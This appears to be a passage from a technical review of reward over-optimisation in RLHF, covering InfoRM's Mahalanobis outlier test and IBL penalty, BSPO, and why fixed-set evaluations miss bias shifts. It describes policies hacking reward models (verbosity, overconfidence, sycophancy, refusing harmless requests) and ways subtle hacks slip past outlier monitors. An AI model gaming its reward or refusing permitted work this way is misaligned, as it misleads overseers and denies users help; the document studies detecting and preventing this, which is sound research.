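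The length penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an SFT model's longer answers tend to be less confident, because expressing doubt takes extra words. Let length and confidence be normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, and let the reward be 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy shifts each feature by its own weight plus −0.5 times the other feature's weight:

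| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 × confidence | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The reward for length had been keeping the policy's confidence low, so removing that reward makes the policy more confident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

A test on a fixed set of answers would not detect this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on such a set can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem to another bias or lowers true quality. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward for every answer in the set, because the policy goes on to write different answers. They also examined 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm that it worked.

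They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the repaired reward model, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Developers should then measure correctness and check length, confidence and sycophancy together for changes, including in features the repair did not target.

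## Detecting and penalising over-optimised answers

A better reward model still makes errors, and a test on a fixed set of answers can't show which errors a policy will exploit. Developers can also monitor the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning and penalise those that the reward model is likely to misjudge. The InfoRM researchers took this approach after noticing that over-optimised answers were outliers in their reward model's latent space.

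### From repairing the reward model to watching the policy

The SFT model's answers form a cluster in InfoRM's latent space. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that many of an over-optimised policy's answers fell far outside this cluster, a pattern they did not see in a reward model without a bottleneck. They therefore proposed the Cluster Separation Index, which measures how far the policy's answers deviate from the cluster as a group. A high value is a sign of over-optimisation. The index needs no gold model, so developers can use it in real training runs to adjust InfoRM's settings or stop training early.

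In October 2025, Miao and colleagues replaced the index with a statistical test and added a penalty based on the same idea. They argue that reward models are hard to make robust, so reinforcement learning will always rely on imperfect scores.

Their own results support this argument. The 2024 experiments with human preference data used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. The 2025 paper calls this mix low-risk because harmlessness prompts lead to reward hacking more often, and its main experiments use equal numbers of each. InfoRM alone still beat a standard reward model on every test. But on Anthropic-Harmless, it lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four language models. It won 25.1% of comparisons and lost 27.3% with Llama3-8B, and won 29.7% and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. Policies trained with InfoRM also got somewhat worse on these prompts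 late in training.

One could add a KL penalty to InfoRM, but Miao and colleagues consider it too restrictive. The KL penalty depends on the probability of each token, so an answer can be penalised heavily just for using words that the SFT model rarely uses. They wanted a penalty that depends on where the whole answer lies in the latent space.

### Mahalanobis distance

To measure how unusual an answer is, Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance D:

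D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the answer's latent vector, and μ is the average vector of the SFT model's answers. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the SFT vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations between the answer and the average.

Suppose the latent space has two independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The point (3, 1) then has D² = 9 + 1 = 10, and (1, 2) has D² = 1 + 4 = 5.

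The covariance matters when dimensions are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, SFT answers that are high on one dimension are usually high on the other. The point (2, 2) fits this pattern and has a D² of 4.4, while (2, −2) breaks it and has a D² of 40. Straight-line distance would be the same for both points. When Miao and colleagues compared distance measures on Llama2-7B's answers to AlpacaFarm prompts, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked answers from the rest.

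### The chi-squared test

If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each dimension. This gives a p-value for every answer, the probability that an SFT answer would lie at least as far from the average. In two dimensions the formula is simple:

p = e^(−D²/2)

The p-value is e^(−5), or about 0.007, for the point (3, 1) and e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, for (1, 2). Miao and colleagues flag answers with p below 0.01, so they would flag the first but not the second. They measure the severity of reward hacking by the share of the policy's answers that they flag, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

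With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training a Llama2-7B policy. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, the early-stopped policy did better than both the fully trained policy and one trained with a KL penalty.

MOP also helped to choose InfoRM's β, which sets the strength of the bottleneck. The share of flagged answers rose late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low when β was 0.1 or above. GPT-4's judgements of answer quality also favoured 0.1.

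The test is designed to flag about 1% of ordinary SFT answers, but the true rate may be higher. Miao and colleagues discard SFT vectors outside a high-probability region to make the distribution look more normal. If they estimate μ and Σ from the remaining vectors, the cluster looks tighter than it is. In two dimensions, discarding the outermost 10% would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3%. They also transform the vectors in a way that makes hacked answers stand out more. MOP is therefore better suited to comparing training runs than to estimating how many answers are hacked.

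### Penalising distance during training

The penalty, called Information Bottleneck Latent (IBL) regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the distance from the reward:

reward = score − γ · D

The best value of γ in their tests was 0.1. In this example, the penalty reverses the order of two answers (the scores are invented):

| Latent vector | Score | D | Reward with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 1.68 |
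| (1, 2) | 1.95 | 2.24 | 1.73 |

IBL uses the distance itself and not its square, and it applies to every answer, including those that the test would not flag.

The penalty takes little compute because it uses the SFT model's answers only once, before training, to estimate μ and Σ. A KL penalty, by contrast, requires the SFT model's probability for every token the policy writes.

### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

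Miao and colleagues also claim that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the lowest reward consistent with the data. Their derivation considers every reward model whose weights are close enough to the estimated ones. Worst-case optimisation with an ensemble is similar, but it takes the lowest score from only a handful of reward models.

It assumes the score is a weighted sum of the features in the latent vector. The more a feature varies between the answers people compared, the better the preference data determine its weight.

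Suppose the estimated weights of two independent features are both 1, but the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.1. If the data leave the first weight uncertain by 0.1, they leave the second uncertain by 1. An answer one unit above average on the first feature gains at least 0.9 points, while an answer one unit above average on the second might gain nothing. The Mahalanobis distances of these answers are 1 and 10, so the uncertainty in each score is exactly 0.1 × D. In general,

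lowest plausible reward = estimated reward − √B · D

where B limits how far the true weights can be from the estimated ones. With γ in place of √B, the formula is the same as IBL's.

The equivalence depends on assumptions that the experiments don't fully meet. The derivation assumes that the score is a weighted sum, but InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. It also assumes that the answers in the preference data came from the SFT model, but the experiments used Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which is older than all four language models.

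One step is also stricter than pessimism requires. Pessimistic reinforcement learning uses the one set of weights that makes the policy's average reward as low as possible. Miao and colleagues instead choose the worst weights separately for each answer, and treat the two calculations as equal. A single set of weights would penalise only a shift in the policy's average vector, so the SFT model would incur no penalty. IBL penalises each answer for its own distance, even when the policy's average has not moved.

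The pessimism also covers only uncertainty about the weights that best predict people's choices, so it gives no protection against biases that labellers share.

### Results on four language models

Miao and colleagues trained policies based on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 again compared the policies' answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost. The rest were ties.

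| Language model | Against InfoRM alone, Helpful | Against InfoRM alone, Harmless | Against InfoRM with KL, Helpful | Against InfoRM with KL, Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 |

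Adding IBL to InfoRM usually helped little on the helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone already avoided visible over-optimisation, but it helped much more on the harmlessness prompts. Compared with the KL penalty, IBL had a large advantage on helpfulness and a small one on harmlessness. A KL penalty strong enough for the harmlessness prompts apparently lowers quality on the helpfulness prompts, and IBL avoids much of this loss. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues chose the KL coefficient from eight values.

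They also reran ensembles and WARM. These are the wins and losses of InfoRM with IBL against each of them on Anthropic-Helpful:

| Opponent | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9–13.6 | 38.1–20.8 | 47.5–16.2 | 38.1–19.9 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5–16.7 | 37.8–20.9 | 61.9–14.3 | 50.2–16.3 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 50.3–15.9 | 39.3–20.1 | 56.1–15.6 | 49.0–16.9 |
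| WARM | 61.8–10.6 | 48.8–15.5 | 64.5–13.0 | 60.6–12.7 |

WARM lost by the widest margin with every language model. In Ramé and colleagues' summarisation experiments, by contrast, merging two reward models worked better than averaging their scores. No rule for combining scores was reliably better than the others. The mean did best with Mistral and Qwen, and the minimum did best with the two Llama models, though only barely with Llama3-8B.

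The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the ensembles. The tables list a KL penalty only for the standard reward model and InfoRM, so the ensembles probably ran without one. Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty to stop over-optimisation completely, even with conservative rules. The tables also give no error margins, which matters most for the close results, such as 28.2% to 24.2%.

### Are hacked answers always outliers?

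Both MOP and IBL assume that hacked answers lie far from the SFT model's answers and good ones close to them. Miao and colleagues checked this with all four language models on 15 datasets, ranging from general instructions to questions with false premises, using GPT-4 to label the hacked answers. In every case, the plots show the hacked answers well outside the SFT cluster and most other answers inside it.

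However, the instructions given to GPT-4 described only three kinds of hacking: severe repetition, refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. All three are conspicuous, and a reasonable SFT model should rarely produce them. The instructions did not mention flattery, confident false claims or vagueness. The plots therefore show that conspicuous hacks are outliers, but do not establish whether subtler ones are too.

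In some reward hacks, the policy gives an ordinary kind of answer too often, such as the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. No single list is very unusual, so a test that checks answers one at a time can miss the increase.

A small shift shared by all answers is also hard to detect this way. Suppose training moves every answer by one standard deviation along one dimension. In a two-dimensional latent space, the test would flag about 4% of them, compared with 1% before. InfoRM typically uses at least 128 dimensions, and with 128 the test would flag only about 1.2%, because random variation in the other dimensions hides the shift. Comparing averages would reveal it easily, since the average of 100 answers would have moved by ten standard errors.

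Good answers can also be outliers. InfoRM computes the score from the latent vector, so an answer can't score much higher than the SFT model's answers unless its vector is different. If the score is a weighted sum, as in the pessimism argument, then

(score − average SFT score) / standard deviation of SFT scores ≤ D

An answer that scores four standard deviations above average must therefore have a distance of at least 4. In two dimensions, the test flags everything beyond 3.03, so it would flag this answer whether it was excellent or overrated. The problem is smaller in 128 dimensions, where the cut-off is about 13, but the test also misses more hacks there.

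The same reasoning suggests that IBL does little to limit some kinds of over-optimisation. Suppose the score equals the first coordinate of the latent vector, and γ is 0.1. Moving from (1, 0) to (3, 0) raises the score by 2 but the penalty by only 0.2, and every further step in that direction also raises the score more than the penalty. IBL would mainly discourage changes that earn no reward, such as moving from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Penalising the squared distance would eventually stop the policy from moving further, because each step would add a larger penalty than the last. InfoRM's score is not a weighted sum, and its gains may level off with distance, which could explain why IBL works better in practice than this example suggests.

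The test flagged very few answers from policies trained with IBL, but this is weak evidence that few of them were hacks, because IBL directly penalises the distance the test measures. GPT-4's preference for these policies' answers is better evidence, and it also suggests that the penalty did not suppress many good answers.

The link between hacks and outliers seems specific to InfoRM. In a standard reward model's latent space, only some outliers were hacked answers, so developers can't simply add the test or the penalty to an existing reward model.

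### Behaviour-supported regularisation

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, look for unfamiliar tokens instead of unfamiliar answers. They also compare the policy's answers with the reward model's training data, not with the SFT model's answers. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), works as follows:

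1. The reward model keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer. It learns both to score answers and to predict the next token in its training data.
2. During PPO, the reward model estimates how likely each of the policy's tokens would be in that data. A token with a probability below 0.0001 counts as unsupported.
3. PPO uses a value model to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. After an unsupported token, BSPO trains the value model to predict −15, which is lower than any real reward.
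4. PPO compares the predictions before and after each token, so it makes the unsupported token less likely.

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 2.0 for the unfinished answer "Restart the". If the next word is "computer", the prediction might rise to 2.1. If the next word is bizarre instead, the prediction would fall to −15, even if the reward model would have scored the finished answer highly.

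A conservative ensemble or a KL penalty also changes the rewards for familiar answers. BSPO leaves the value of a supported token unchanged, unless the policy tends to write unsupported tokens after it. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The proof assumes exact knowledge of which tokens occur in the training data, but in practice the method uses estimated probabilities and a cut-off. Cut-offs from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked well, but training was slower with 0.001 or 0.0000001.

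Dai and colleagues tested whether reward models make more mistakes on unsupported answers, which contain at least one unsupported token. They paired the answers that policies wrote during PPO with the initial model's answers to the same prompts, and used a gold model to decide which was better. Over three training runs, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported answers, but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones.

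Unsupported tokens may not be the only cause of this gap. They became more common as training went on, which also gave the policy more time to exploit the proxy. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported token by chance. If one token in 1,000 is unsupported, about 10% of 100-token answers will contain one, but 39% of 500-token answers will. Some of the proxy's errors may therefore come from rewarding longer answers.

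### How BSPO compares with ensembles

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B policies against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They compared BSPO with standard PPO, a KL penalty, a method that holds the proxy score at a fixed threshold, and ensembles of four reward models that used either the minimum or the variance rule. They did not test InfoRM or WARM.

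BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its gold score rose throughout training. Most of the other methods, including ensembles, still over-optimised. BSPO remained stable at KL distances where policies with a KL penalty had begun to deteriorate. It kept its lead when the researchers flipped 15% of the labels.

In a more realistic experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset, with no gold model, and GPT-4o judged the policies' answers. These are the win rates against the initial model:

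| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The reward model's score rose throughout training with all three methods. After 158 steps, BSPO beat the ensemble in 56.8% of comparisons. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a test of about 250 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about three percentage points. BSPO's improvement over the initial model is therefore fairly clear, but its lead over the ensemble is less certain.

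BSPO's definition of an unfamiliar answer misses bad answers that consist entirely of common tokens. Repetitive answers are a likely example, because language models often give a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. IBL may handle this case better, since repetitive answers were among the outliers in InfoRM's latent space. BSPO can also penalise good answers. If 20,000 names were equally plausible at some point in an answer, each would have a probability of 0.00005, so even the correct name would count as unsupported.

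Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model and won't correct wrong preferences the model learned from its data. Padding an answer with ordinary phrases, for example, adds no unsupported tokens for BSPO to penalise. Even so, BSPO's answers stayed at a moderate length in the simulation. Those from standard PPO and the variance-rule ensemble grew almost to the maximum length, while the minimum rule kept answers shorter.
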